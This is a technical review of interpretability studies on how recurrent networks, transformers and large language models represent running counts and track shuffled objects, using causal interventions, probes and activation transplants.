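An IIA of 0.946 means that about one swap in twenty gives the wrong output. In the Multi-Object GRUs, the IIA falls fairly smoothly as the counts get larger, and it also falls as the source's and target's counts get further apart. Grant and colleagues therefore call such variables "graded" or "symbol-like". An integer variable in a computer program, by contrast, works equally well at 3 and at 19, and replacing 3 with 19 is no harder than replacing it with 4.

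They compare this pattern to the size and distance effects in human number judgements. People are also less accurate with larger numbers, so the comparison fits the size effect. It fits the distance effect less well, because people find it harder to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, while the swaps fail more often when the counts are far apart.

One possible cause is that training contains many more small counts than large ones, because counting a row of 20 items includes every smaller count. The data used to fit the rotation are skewed too, because Grant and colleagues drew both the quantity and the position within the sequence at random. In 10,000 training swaps, the source count should be 1 about 1,500 times and 20 only about a dozen times. The rotation may therefore be inaccurate for large counts even if the network's own arithmetic is accurate.

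The distance effect could also come from an incomplete swap. Suppose the network has an exact counter, but the swapped directions contain only 95% of the count signal and the rest stays in the target. The new count is then $0.95 \times \text{source} + 0.05 \times \text{target}$. If the two counts differ by 4, the result is off by 0.2, and a network that rounds to the nearest whole number still gives the right answer. If they differ by 12, the result is off by 0.6 and rounds to the wrong number. The distance effect therefore doesn't by itself show that the network's number variable is imprecise on natural inputs, where the same networks are at least 99% accurate.

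Other networks show graded number codes without any swapping. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot* (2026), the activity of number-sensitive units followed the logarithm of the number ($R^2$ of about 0.9), although this result is only correlational. On a logarithmic scale, 19 and 20 are much closer together than 1 and 2, which could make larger numbers easier to confuse.

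### One token for both halves

The Same-Object task changes only the tokens, yet the rotation fails for the GRUs, with an IIA of about 0.37 for both Up-Down variables. The LSTMs still score about 0.95 on these variables, but they also score 0.80 or more on the Up-Up variables, so even a rotation separates the two programs less clearly on this task.

GRUs also scored poorly on this task in 2024, with 0.52 and 0.60 for the Up-Down variables. Grant and colleagues contrasted it with the Multi-Object task because a network could solve it by copying tokens, without an explicit notion of quantity. But when all the tokens in a row are identical, a network must still store their number in some form to copy the row.

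The two main directions of variation in one Same-Object GRU suggest a different form. The state moves along a line during reading, as before. At T, it jumps back to the start of a parallel line and moves forward again, with a step size and stopping point that depend on the quantity. Grant and colleagues wrote another program, Increment-Up, to imitate this. It measures progress along a track of length 20. During reading, it moves one unit per item. At T, it resets its progress to zero and changes its step to 20 divided by the number of items. After five items the step is 4, so it reaches the end of the track after five responses. With a rotation, Increment-Up had an IIA of 58.1% in one Same-Object GRU, which is better than the average for Up-Down but still low.

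They then replaced the rotation with a linear alignment map,

$$z = X(h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the network's state, $X$ is an invertible matrix, $b$ is a shift, and $z$ holds the aligned variables. The swap works as before. Unlike a rotation, $X$ can stretch and skew the space, so the directions for two variables don't have to be at right angles. With this map, the Same-Object GRUs scored above 95% on both Up-Down and Up-Up, which are different programs.

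A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose its state holds two numbers. The first is the count $c$ (items minus responses), which determines when the network stops. The second is the number of responses so far, $r$, which the network retains but never uses. This network follows the Up-Down program. The Demo Count of the Up-Up program equals $c + r$, so a linear map can treat $c + r$ as one variable and $r$ as the other.

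Suppose the target run has read five items and given two responses, so $c = 3$ and $r = 2$, and the source run has read seven items and given none. The experimenter replaces the target's Demo Count of 5 with 7 and keeps $r = 2$. Inverting the map gives $c = 7 - 2 = 5$, and the network produces five more responses, as Up-Up predicts. The network therefore passes the test for Demo Count, a variable it doesn't use. No rotation could achieve this for every pair of runs, because the swapped direction would have to lie entirely along $c$ to transfer all of $c$, and it would then carry no information about $r$.

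High scores with a linear map therefore show that a program's variables can be computed from the state by adding and subtracting, and that an experimenter can control the network through them. Grant and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion about the Same-Object GRUs, and do not say that these networks have separate Count and Phase variables like those in the Multi-Object networks. With a linear map, the Multi-Object networks score above 0.91 on both Up-Up variables. The worked example implies that a state containing only the count and the phase could not do this, so their states must retain some further trace of how many items or responses there have been.

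The linear map did less well on Increment-Up, reaching 72.2% in a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% in a Same-Object GRU, with one network tested for each. This is probably because the program divides by the number of items, which a linear map can't do. These lower scores make the high scores for the other programs more informative, although 89.4% isn't very low for a negative control. Nonlinear maps don't have this limit, and Sutter and colleagues used them to obtain near-perfect IIAs in randomly initialised networks.

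When the linear map is allowed only one dimension per variable, much of the difference between the tasks returns. The IIA for the Count is 0.944 in the Multi-Object GRUs but 0.68 in the Same-Object ones, so one dimension of the state is enough to control the count in the first case but often not in the second.

### Transformers that recount at every step

Because a transformer can attend to all earlier parts of the sequence, it could follow the Context Distributed program instead of keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues studied two-layer transformers with one attention operation per layer, some with rotary positional codes and some with no positional codes.

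Their first test replaced the whole output of layer 1 at the latest response token with the output from another run. If that vector stored the count, the swap would make the network respond as the source run did. The swap left the original answer unchanged in 96.4% of cases in the Multi-Object transformers with rotary codes, and in 94.9% in the Variable-Length version. A high score here means that the swap had no effect, which is the reverse of the usual IIA.

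Any running count that passes from one position to the next must be present in the output of layer 1. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Information from earlier tokens can first reach a position through the attention in layer 1, and the attention in layer 2 is the last operation that can carry it to later positions. A search of the layer 1 output for the Up-Down Count, using a rotation, found an IIA of only 0.127.

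To get positive evidence for recounting, Grant and colleagues swapped the value a single token contributes to the sum. Suppose the target has three items and two responses, so the sum is 1 and the network should give one more response. Replacing the last response's contribution (−1) with an item's (+1) makes the sum 3, so under Context Distributed the network should give three more. The transformers with rotary codes had an IIA of 0.800 for this variable on the Multi-Object task.

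On the Variable-Length task, where position no longer indicates the count, the IIA was 0.935. The supplement lists this figure under the Same-Object task, but the main text attributes it to the Variable-Length task. The increase suggests that networks in the ordinary task relied partly on summing and partly on the position of T as a shortcut. The attention weights in the Multi-Object networks are consistent with this, since they were surprisingly low for earlier R tokens when the network was computing whether to stop.

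The averaging in attention, which makes counting hard in general, does less harm here. This task only requires the network to detect when the sum is zero, and an average of +1s and −1s is zero exactly when their sum is. For a response token in a single layer without positional codes, the output is

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i v_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of attention to token $i$ and $v_i$ is the vector that the token contributes. Every D has the same strength and vector, wherever it stands, and so does every R. An experimenter can therefore imitate an extra response by adding $s_r v_r$ to the top of the fraction and $s_r$ to the bottom, where $r$ stands for an R token. Adding the corresponding terms for a D has the opposite effect. In a one-layer transformer trained on a simplified task without start or T tokens, Grant and colleagues used such changes to move the end token to the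 predicted place in 100% of cases.

This method should become less reliable for long rows, even if the network weighs every token equally. One response before the end of a trial with $n$ items, the network has to distinguish an average of $1/(2n-1)$ from zero. That average is 1/39 for 20 items and 1/5,999 for 3,000 items. A Context Distributed program on an ordinary computer avoids this problem because it keeps the sum as a whole number.

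Grant and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why these transformers can't carry a running state. Suppose the state after token $t$ can only come from the state after token $t-1$ and the new token, as in the Up-Down program:

$$s_t = g(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Before the first attention layer, only the starting state $s_0$ is available. The first layer can pass it to position 1, which computes $s_1$. Position 2 can't use $s_1$ until the second layer, because attention reads only the outputs of the layer before. Position 3 can't use $s_2$ until the third layer, and so on, so the network needs at least $t$ layers to reach $s_t$. A trial with 20 items takes 20 steps before T arrives, which requires at least 20 layers, and these networks have two.

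The proof assumes that each state comes only from the one before. A transformer can get a count in other ways, for example by adding up all the tokens at once or by merging partial counts over several layers. So the proof rules out step-by-step updating in shallow transformers, but it doesn't show that a position never contains the count. The swaps are the evidence that later steps don't use such a count. Grant and colleagues also note an exception for transformers that write out intermediate steps, because these can save their running state as text and read it back.

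### What was outside the training range

None of the main tests used a count above 20, and the four held-out quantities within that range are less new than they appear. For example, the count passes through four in every row of five or more items and in every response to such a row, but the network never saw a T arrive in training when the count was exactly four. For the Up-Down program, this combines a familiar count with a familiar token, so success is a mild form of systematic generalisation. The Up-Up program, however, must hold its Demo Count at four throughout the responses, which is completely new.

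The interventions go further, because they produce sequences whose two halves don't match, while training contained only correct sequences. Suppose the target network has read three items and given one response, and the experimenter sets its count to seven. If the swap works, the network gives seven more responses, so the sequence ends up with three items and eight responses. If the network stores only a count and a phase, its new state is the same as the one after eight items and one response, which occurs in training. If it also retains a trace of the three items, the swap may have created an off-distribution state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common intervention methods often create such states.

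According to the supplement, when a swap takes place during reading, more items may follow before T, but only as many as keep the count at or below the task's maximum. The supplement doesn't mention this limit where it describes the data for the graded-count plots, for which the researchers added 1, 4 or 12 items after the swap. Without a limit, a source count of 17 followed by 12 more items would become 29. Some of the errors at large counts would then be failures outside the training range, and they would reveal little about how graded the variable is inside it.

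Later work on the same tasks uses only 1 to 20 items. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, trained GRUs on two new tasks. In one, the number of responses is the remainder after dividing the quantity by 4, and in the other, it is the quantity rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. A single number variable could be isolated in each kind of network using a rotation, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well. The networks had therefore learned number codes that depend on the task, even though each code behaves like a number variable within its own network.

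An experimenter could push a count past 20 by adding to it instead of swapping in a count from another run. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) does something similar in another state-tracking task. It estimates how the activations change when a running count goes up by one, then adds a multiple of that change while keeping the input word the same. The paper warns that this may not change the count exactly or leave everything else unchanged. In the matching task, the method could set a count of 25 without a source run that had read 25 items. This might well work more easily in an LSTM than in a GRU, whose state is bounded.

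## Counting in large language models

Grant and colleagues chose the range of 1 to 20, so they knew which counts were in their networks' training data. Any counting ability a large language model has comes from a vast body of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, but experimenters can still measure how far it counts correctly. Dai and Fan (2026) did this for 205 models in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*. They gave each model a row such as "a, a, a, a", asked how many times "a" occurs, and told it to reply with a single integer. The total is a latent state variable, and the identical items make it hard to keep track with notes, because a model that writes "37" partway along the row can't mark which "a" was the thirty-seventh.

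### Counting capacity

Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it returns the exact count more often than not. The length of the first wrong answer would be a poor substitute, because early errors are usually isolated slips. In 284 of their 296 measurements, the model gave a right answer at some length beyond its first error. (There are more measurements than models because they tested many models both with and without written reasoning.)

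They asked about each length once, in ascending order, and recorded only whether the answer was exact. They then looked for the cut that best divides the record into a mostly right stretch and a mostly wrong one. Suppose the first $k$ of $n$ lengths contain $c_1$ exact answers and the rest contain $c_2$. The two accuracy rates are $\hat{p}_1 = c_1/k$ and $\hat{p}_2 = c_2/(n-k)$. Each stretch adds its own term to the log-likelihood of the record. For a stretch of $m$ lengths with $c$ exact answers, that term is

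$$g(c, m) = c \ln\frac{c}{m} + (m-c)\ln\frac{m-c}{m}$$

A cut after length $k$ therefore has a log-likelihood of $g(c_1, k) + g(c_2, n-k)$. The capacity is the cut with the highest log-likelihood, provided that $\hat{p}_1$ is above one half and $\hat{p}_2$ is below it. This log-likelihood must also exceed that of a single rate for the whole record by more than $\ln n$.

For example, suppose a model is right on lengths 1 to 10 except at 7, and wrong on lengths 11 to 20 except at 14. A cut at 10 gives rates of 0.9 and 0.1 and a log-likelihood of −6.5. A cut at 6, just before the first error, gives −8.4, and a single rate of 0.5 gives −13.9. The cut at 10 improves on the single rate by 7.4, which is more than $\ln 20$ (about 3.0), so the capacity is 10.

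In every measurement that reached a clear boundary, the model lost count well before the ceiling of 3,000 items. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. Between the earliest and latest release years, the median capacity rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can take in) grew about 80-fold. Capacity fell in some product lines, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, where it dropped from 622 to 133 across three successive releases.

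Accuracy collapses abruptly, typically falling from above 80% to below 20% over a range of item counts about a tenth the size of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was still right at least 80% of the time at 313 items and at most 20% of the time by 345. This abrupt drop does not rule out a counter that drifts, because exact scoring makes even gradual drift look sudden, as with the leaky counter described earlier.

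The wrong answers are better evidence against a simple leak. A leaky counter's undercount grows steadily as the row gets longer. Dai and Fan found small errors at every scale, but some answers were off by a constant round amount, such as 100 or 50, and others were the same round number whatever the true count was. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond its capacity. When they asked it for only the last digit of the count, it was right in 233 of 240 trials, at lengths up to 479. A leak would corrupt the last digit first. However, this model writes about 1,800 tokens of reasoning before it answers, so it may lose the hundred in that written reasoning rather than in an internal number code.

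### Changing the symbols

A counter that worked on abstract items would count any symbol equally well. Dai and Fan tested whether language models count this way by varying the item and the separator. The table gives the capacities of five of their models.

| Model | a, comma | α, comma | a, space | a, vertical bar | a, section sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning off | 370 | 96 | 141 | 97 | 42 |
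| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 217 | 295 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 189 | 177 | 125 | 170 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 89 | 84 | 42 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28 | 41 | 11 | 32 | 17 |

Repeated scans of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so the smaller differences mean little. The fall from 89 to 19 in Claude Sonnet 5 is far too large to be explained by differences between scans. The number of tokens per item doesn't explain such falls either, since it accounts for only about 1% of the variation within a model.

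Models nevertheless tend to keep their rank when the symbols change. Across 16 models and 11 combinations of symbols, differences between models account for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between symbols account for 6%. The 77% partly reflects how widely the 16 models differ. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares are 39% and 30%. Counting capacity is therefore a reasonable way to rank very different models, but a model doesn't have a single counter that works equally well on all symbols.

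Some of these results could come from models using separators as a shortcut for counting. Dai and Fan summarise *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Hasani et al., 2025) as locating an internal counter that updates at each item and uses separators as a shortcut. Such a counter might do well with commas, which separate lists in ordinary writing, and badly with section signs. The shortcut doesn't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 falls from 370 to 96 when the commas stay and only the letter changes.

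### When reasoning helps

Writing out intermediate steps could in principle give a model the running state that a single pass through its layers can't maintain. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, even though the typical model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen of the reasoning models reached their output limit before they clearly lost count, but quadrupling the limit moved the median by only one item.

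Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, and in 434 of them the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning. Many models listed items one by one but counted their own list instead of the row, and that list could run far past the end of the row or stop at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before it wrote that it still had to count the actual string.

Models have much less trouble with tasks of similar length if every step has a distinct name. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count 89 letters, followed a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word". Dai and Fan conclude that a model can keep track of a running value while reasoning as long as it can tie the value to a recognisable place in the input.

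In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested counting with distinguishable items. They scattered between 1 and 20 short records about cities through passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models how many records there were. In the shortest passages, the median accuracy across twelve groups of models without reasoning was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and zero for twenty. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, averaged over all counts and lengths. A reasoning model can name each city as it finds it, but it can't tell identical letters apart this way.

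### Reading and editing the count in six open models

Dai and Fan next examined six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The models answered without reasoning first. At all four depths tested, a linear probe could recover the count from the model's state at the last prompt token. The probe was most exact in the early layers, where its rounded output was correct 69 to 96% of the time. By the last layer, this accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

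Dai and Fan cite two other studies from 2026 with similar findings. Venkatesh found that Llama and Qwen models hold nearly exact count information, but a late feed-forward block (a part of a layer that processes each position separately) overwrites it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta and colleagues found that models encode the number of characters early and that the final feed-forward blocks suppress this information. On this view, a model can give a wrong answer even when it has encoded the count accurately.

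Beyond the capacity limit, the reading from the first probed layer rose less with each extra item. For rows between 1.0 and 1.2 times the capacity, it rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose in all six models. No layer's reading matched the exact count more than 11% of the time.

Dai and Fan interpret this as a collapse of the internal representation, with rough information about magnitude surviving in the early layers. They may be right, but they fitted the probes only on counts within capacity and then extrapolated. If the states for successive counts bend away from a straight line, a linear probe will give wrong values for the larger counts even if the model encodes them well. Fitting the probes on longer rows too would help distinguish the two explanations.

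To test whether the models use the direction that the probe reads, Dai and Fan moved the last token's state along it to values that corresponded to other counts, including some slightly beyond capacity. The answer stayed the same in nearly every case. The only exceptions were in the last two layers they tested in GPT-OSS-120B, where extreme values sometimes produced one particular wrong number.

This null result is more informative in the last layer than in the early ones. In the last layer, replacing the entire state with one from another prompt (the donor) transferred the first token of the donor's answer in all 20 trials for every model. Editing the state there can therefore change the answer, but the answer evidently doesn't depend on the fitted direction. In the early layers, even replacing the entire state rarely had any effect, because later layers recomputed the answer from the rest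 of the prompt. A failed edit to one direction there is therefore little evidence about that direction in particular.

Dai and Fan also found a set of directions at the last token that does transfer the answer in five of the six models. The model uses these directions to choose which number to output, and they work the same way when it copies a number or looks one up in a list. They form a general output channel, so controlling them doesn't mean controlling a counter.

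### Moving the count along the row

The item positions are a more promising place to intervene, because a count may build up there before it reaches the last token. Dai and Fan recorded the states along a long row. From some point in the row onwards, they then replaced the count-related part of each item's state with that of an item up to eight places earlier or later. If the model used an exact counter at these positions, replacing each part with the one from six items later would raise its answer by 6.

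The answer moved in three of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 4 26B, but only when Dai and Fan edited layers around the middle of the network. On average, it changed by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item by which they shifted the count. A shift of +6 would therefore raise the answer by between 1 and 3, which would count as a failure under interchange intervention accuracy because that measure gives no partial credit. Random edits of the same size generally had much smaller effects, although in one layer of GPT-OSS-20B they moved the answer by 0.20 per item, compared with 0.34 for the count edit. This is good evidence that these models use the count at the item positions, but editing that count gives weak control over the answer compared with the Multi-Object recurrent networks.

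The edit had no effect on the other three models. Dai and Fan tested only four layers in each, and they note that the relevant layers may lie between those four or that these models may read the count in a way the edit doesn't affect.

Beyond capacity, the same edit stopped working in all six models, with an effect of at most 0.1 per item. In Gemma 4 26B, random edits now changed the answer strongly, even though this edit did not. Dai and Fan also compressed the states along an overlong row so that its last item looked like the largest count within capacity. Gemma 4 26B then answered with the compressed count, which suggests that its later layers still worked when they received a familiar value. This compression did not work in the other five models.

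A more complete transplant gave stronger control. Dai and Fan took the states of the last eight to twelve items in a donor row, from an early layer upwards, and inserted them at the same places in another row. They left the text unchanged and let the model read further items. If those states carry the count, the model should continue from the donor row's total. GPT-OSS-20B gave exactly the predicted answer in 10 of 13 held-out cases, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and GPT-OSS-120B in 7 of 18. Transplants between rows with the same count changed nothing, so the insertion itself didn't cause the changed answers.

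These transplants copy everything at those positions, and in a row of identical items the count rises with position, so they can't show that the models have a count separate from length. Grant and colleagues separated count from position by adding filler tokens. When Dai and Fan mixed target items with distractors, probes could read the count and the total length along nearly separate directions. However, the models gave the right count only 10 to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in plain rows.

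The same transplant had some effect on a task without counting, in which objects swap places and the model reports where they are. Gemma 4 26B's answers matched the donor's arrangement in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% after a sham edit. The model still correctly reported the swap in the text, so the transplant had changed its record of the objects' locations without changing its reading of the latest event. Without any edit, the model could not track the objects beyond two swaps. With reasoning on, it reread the written history and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases, so an edit to the internal state may not last when a model can reread its input.

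### Counter states in a reasoning trace

Shan and colleagues made a similar transplant in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B while the models were writing out their reasoning. Their probes show why writing out the reasoning might help. In Qwen, they tried to identify a record's place in the sequence by finding which position's average state was closest to the model's state. This worked for 98% of states at the items listed in the reasoning, but for only 46% of states at the records in the original passage when the model answered without reasoning.

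Shan and colleagues used traces without item numbers, so that the model couldn't read its progress from the text. They copied the state at the end of one listed item into the end of the item before it. For example, after a transplant from the sixth item into the fifth, a model that tracks its progress through the transplanted state should skip the sixth record and list the seventh next. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When the researchers reinserted the model's own state as a control, Qwen made the same skip in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip, the models almost always continued to the correct next record without another edit.

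The transplant changes the model's place in the list, but the model may not store that place as a number. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, the transferred state also contains the content of the record. A model that stores "the last city was Lima" and retrieves the record after Lima would skip an item in the same way. A transplant from a different passage, where the sixth record names another city, would help distinguish these explanations. If the transferred state carries a count, the model should still move to the seventh record of its own passage.

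Shan and colleagues had less success steering the count when the models answered without reasoning. They fitted a linear direction to the running count at the records and moved the state along it at the last record. Across layers, this didn't reliably raise or lower the answer in either model. They tried it because Hasani and colleagues had managed to steer counts, so the method seems to work in some settings and not in others.

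The shape of the representation may be part of the reason. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model keeps track of the length of a line of text. Shan and colleagues cite that work as an example of counts lying on a curved surface with few dimensions, and they saw a similar curve in their own models. A straight step from the state for 3 towards the state for 10 leaves such a curve and can produce a state unlike those the model normally produces. Dai and Fan's shift along the row partly avoided this, because the inserted values came from states the model had produced at other items. Their unsuccessful edit at the last token used a straight line. The two edits were also made in different places, so comparing them doesn't show that the curve explains the different results.

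### An edit that could not have worked

A null result from an intervention means little unless the same intervention can be shown to change something. *Repetition, Not Length*, the study of text-to-speech models mentioned earlier, is a clear example of this problem. A probe recovered the requested number of repetitions fairly well from the models' late hidden states (median $R^2$ of 0.48), even though the models often spoke the wrong number of repetitions. The researchers wanted to know whether the models used this information.

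The first edit replaced the whole state at 128 consecutive positions. It was too disruptive to interpret, because states from an unrelated sentence changed the count in the model's output 1.34 times as much as states from a sentence with a different number of repetitions. A gentler edit then replaced only the value along the probe's count direction. In three of the four models, the count barely moved, and the result passed the noise threshold set in advance. Taken alone, this result would suggest that these models don't use the count direction.

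The researchers then ran a positive control in one of the three, Qwen3-TTS-1.7B. They applied the same edit to a direction that distinguishes the sentences in which the repeated words appear. A probe could read this direction perfectly, and the sentence affects what the model says, but the edit moved the output at most 1.3% as far as a full switch of sentence would. Because the method barely moved the output even along a direction for something known to affect the speech, its failure to change the count is not evidence against a counter. The study draws no causal conclusion from these edits.

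Successful edits need to be compared with a transplant that has the same count or a random edit of the same size. Null results need a different check, because a random edit that does nothing is reassuring after a success, but after a null result it might only mean that the edit was too weak.

### Whether 50 items is outside the training range

It is unclear whether the collapse at 50 items is a failure of length generalisation, because the training range of a commercial model is unknown and a long row of identical letters is unusual in several ways at once. Its length alone is probably not new to the model, since the median model stops counting correctly after using only 0.045% of its context window. The number 51 isn't new either. Training data may contain few long rows of identical items paired with a correct count, but outsiders don't know how many such examples a model was trained on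 or how large the counts were.

Two models could fail to count past 50 for different reasons, even if their answers look the same. One could have learned only the smaller counts because its training data had many examples up to 50 and hardly any beyond. The other could have had plenty of examples at every length but fail because its internal states for 50 and 51 are too similar to tell apart.

Shan and colleagues give an example of a transformer that fails to count inside its training range. They trained small four-layer transformers to count target characters in jumbled passages of Shakespeare, with counts of 1 to 10. The network that listed the characters before answering reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered immediately levelled off at 21%. Both had the same architecture, training budget and distribution of passages.

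The text-to-speech study included a control for sentence length, one kind of novelty. The researchers compared each sentence containing a repeated word with a sentence of the same word count that had varied words in the same places. For six or more repetitions, the models spoke the repeated version correctly 18.2% of the time and the varied version 94.3%, so length alone can't explain the failure. The models may still fail because repetition is rarer in the training data. Two independent language models rated the varied sentences as less likely in most pairs, which is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, but these ratings don't show what was in the speech models' training data.

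The best evidence for a language model would come from controlling its training range, as Chang and Bisk did with small networks. An experimenter could take an open model with a capacity of about 50 and train it further on rows of up to 100 items. If its capacity rose to about 100 and stopped there, then rose again after training on rows of up to 200, the original collapse would look like a failure to extrapolate. If its capacity stayed near 50 despite many examples of longer rows, the limit would more likely come from how precisely the model can represent a count.

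## Tracking the order of shuffled objects

Unlike a running count, the order of a set of objects has a fixed number of possible values however long the sequence of shuffles, so the size of the state can't explain why a network fails on long ones.

Suppose three cups stand in a row and hide the objects A, B and C. Swapping the first two cups gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Repeating the two swaps gives CBA and then CAB. The input lists only the swaps, so the order is a latent state variable. It has six possible values with three cups and 120 with five.

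The order of the swaps matters. Making the first two in the opposite order gives CAB instead of BCA. A network can count items by adding them up in any order, as the transformers that recompute a count do, but it can't track the cups that way.

### Why five objects make the problem general

In 1986 David Barrington proved that tracking the order of five shuffled objects is as hard as any problem in a large class. The class includes working out whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true, and tracking the state of any machine with a fixed number of states. Barrington showed how to rewrite any problem in the class as a list of shuffles of five objects, so that their final order gives the answer.

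*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that tracking a chess game is also a task of this kind if each move gives only its start and end squares. A fixed series of twelve moves can exchange two pieces, so chess moves can represent any list of shuffles. Standard chess notation also names the piece, which may make the task easier.

Three objects are easier because two small counters are enough to track them. One counter records whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even (the parity), and the other counts rotations of the whole row, starting again after three. Four objects also break down into counters, but five don't. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can track five objects at every length, although nobody has proved it. A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps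 is a circuit of this kind, so if they are right, it can't either. This limit concerns arbitrarily long sequences, so it doesn't explain why Gemma 4 26B, answering without reasoning, lost track of objects after two swaps.

### Algorithms for combining the moves

The obvious program updates the order after each move, as in the example with the cups. A transformer running this program needs about one layer per move, or about 100 layers for 100 moves, for the reason Grant and colleagues gave about running counts.

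A tree algorithm combines neighbouring moves first. In the example, the first two swaps together move the leftmost object to the end and shift the others one place left. The last two swaps together do the same. Applying this compound move twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB, the right answer. Grouping the moves doesn't change the result as long as they stay in order. Each layer doubles the number of moves in a group, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves, since $2^7 = 128$.

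To give the order after every move, a network can run this process at all positions at once. Let $m_{t,l}$ be the combined effect of the last $2^l$ moves up to move $t$. Then

$$m_{t,l} = m_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; m_{t,\,l-1}$$

where the earlier group comes first. The intermediate results are compound moves, so most of them don't state where any object is.

A third possible method uses parity to narrow the answer. Every swap switches the order between even and odd. ABC, BCA and CAB are even, and the other three orders are odd. After four swaps the order must be even, which leaves three candidates out of six. A network can find the parity in a few layers by counting the odd moves in parallel, and then use a tree to work out the rest.

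### Exact up to a fixed length

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that a transformer can follow any machine with a fixed number of states by combining moves in a tree, using a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length. The paper calls a solution with far fewer layers than moves a "shortcut". Such a solution can be exact on every sequence of the chosen length, unlike a shortcut that only fits the training distribution.

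If the task breaks down into counters, the number of layers doesn't need to grow at all. Parity needs only one layer, whose attention adds up the ones in the input and whose feed-forward part turns the sum into "odd" or "even". But the answer alternates each time the sum increases by one, and an ordinary feed-forward network has no simple way to continue that pattern. In the proof, the network stores the answer for each possible sum, which takes 101 entries for sequences of length 100. It is therefore exact for sums up to 100 but has no entry for 101.

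To find out whether training produces such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 tasks, using sequences of length 100. The networks saw at most a million training sequences out of more than $10^{30}$, so they couldn't have memorised the answers. On every task, the best network predicted more than 99% of the states correctly. Tracking the order of five objects took the most layers. The best of twenty runs scored 7.9% with one layer, 32.8% with seven, 51.8% with eight and 99.9% with sixteen. A perfect tree needs only seven layers, so the trained networks probably used more than one layer for each combination or used another method.

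The transformers were much less accurate outside the training distribution, even on sequences of the same length. The researchers trained networks to track parity on 40 bits, with zeros and ones equally likely, and then changed the proportion of ones. The transformers' accuracy fell as the proportion moved away from one half, while an LSTM stayed perfect. One would expect this drop from a network that first counts the ones and then looks up the parity of the count.

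Low counts caused more errors than high ones, although every training sequence passes through low counts near its start. This is probably because low counts rarely occur late in a training sequence. Randomly shifting the positions during training greatly reduced the errors at low counts, which supports this explanation.

On sequences longer than 40, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply on both parity and nested brackets. Shifting the positions improved accuracy but didn't make it perfect. The transformer matched the LSTM's perfect accuracy at the longer lengths tested when it had both a scratchpad and a bias towards recent tokens. With a scratchpad, the network writes down the state after each move and reads it back. This isn't enough on its own, because a network can still compute everything in parallel without using the recorded states. With the bias as well, the transformer followed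 the step-by-step program. Liu and colleagues ran these length tests on parity and brackets, so the results don't show how well the method would work for five objects.

### Finding the algorithm in a trained transformer

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside transformers to see which algorithm the models had learned. For both three and five objects, they generated a million different sequences of 100 moves and used 90% of them for training. A move could be any reordering, not only a swap. In most experiments, they started from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model with twelve layers, and trained it to give the order after every move.

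Their main test is an interchange intervention on a whole stretch of the sequence. They take two sequences that differ only in the first move, and run the network on the altered one. At one layer, they replace the activations from the first move up to a chosen position with those from the original sequence. They then measure how far the output shifts towards the original answer:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}$$

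Here $D$ is the log-probability of the original answer minus that of the altered answer. A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

Because only the first move differs, this test tracks information about that move through the network. If the network combines eight moves in a perfect tree, replacing the first position at the input is enough to restore the answer. After one layer, the answer depends on the first move only through the compound of moves 1 and 2, so the replacement has to extend to the second position. After two layers it has to extend to the fourth, and after three layers to the eighth. The other algorithms would produce different patterns, both in this test and in probes that read the order or its parity at each layer.

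| Algorithm | How far the replacement must reach | Probe for the order | Probe for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | One move further per layer | Improves steadily with depth | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
| Fixed-depth parallel | First move only, then the whole sequence after a fixed layer | Perfect after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Tree | Doubles with each layer | Reads sequences of doubling length | Improves with the order, or stays flat |
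| Parity first | Doubles for a partial effect, whole sequence for a full one | Reads sequences of doubling length | Perfect after a few layers |

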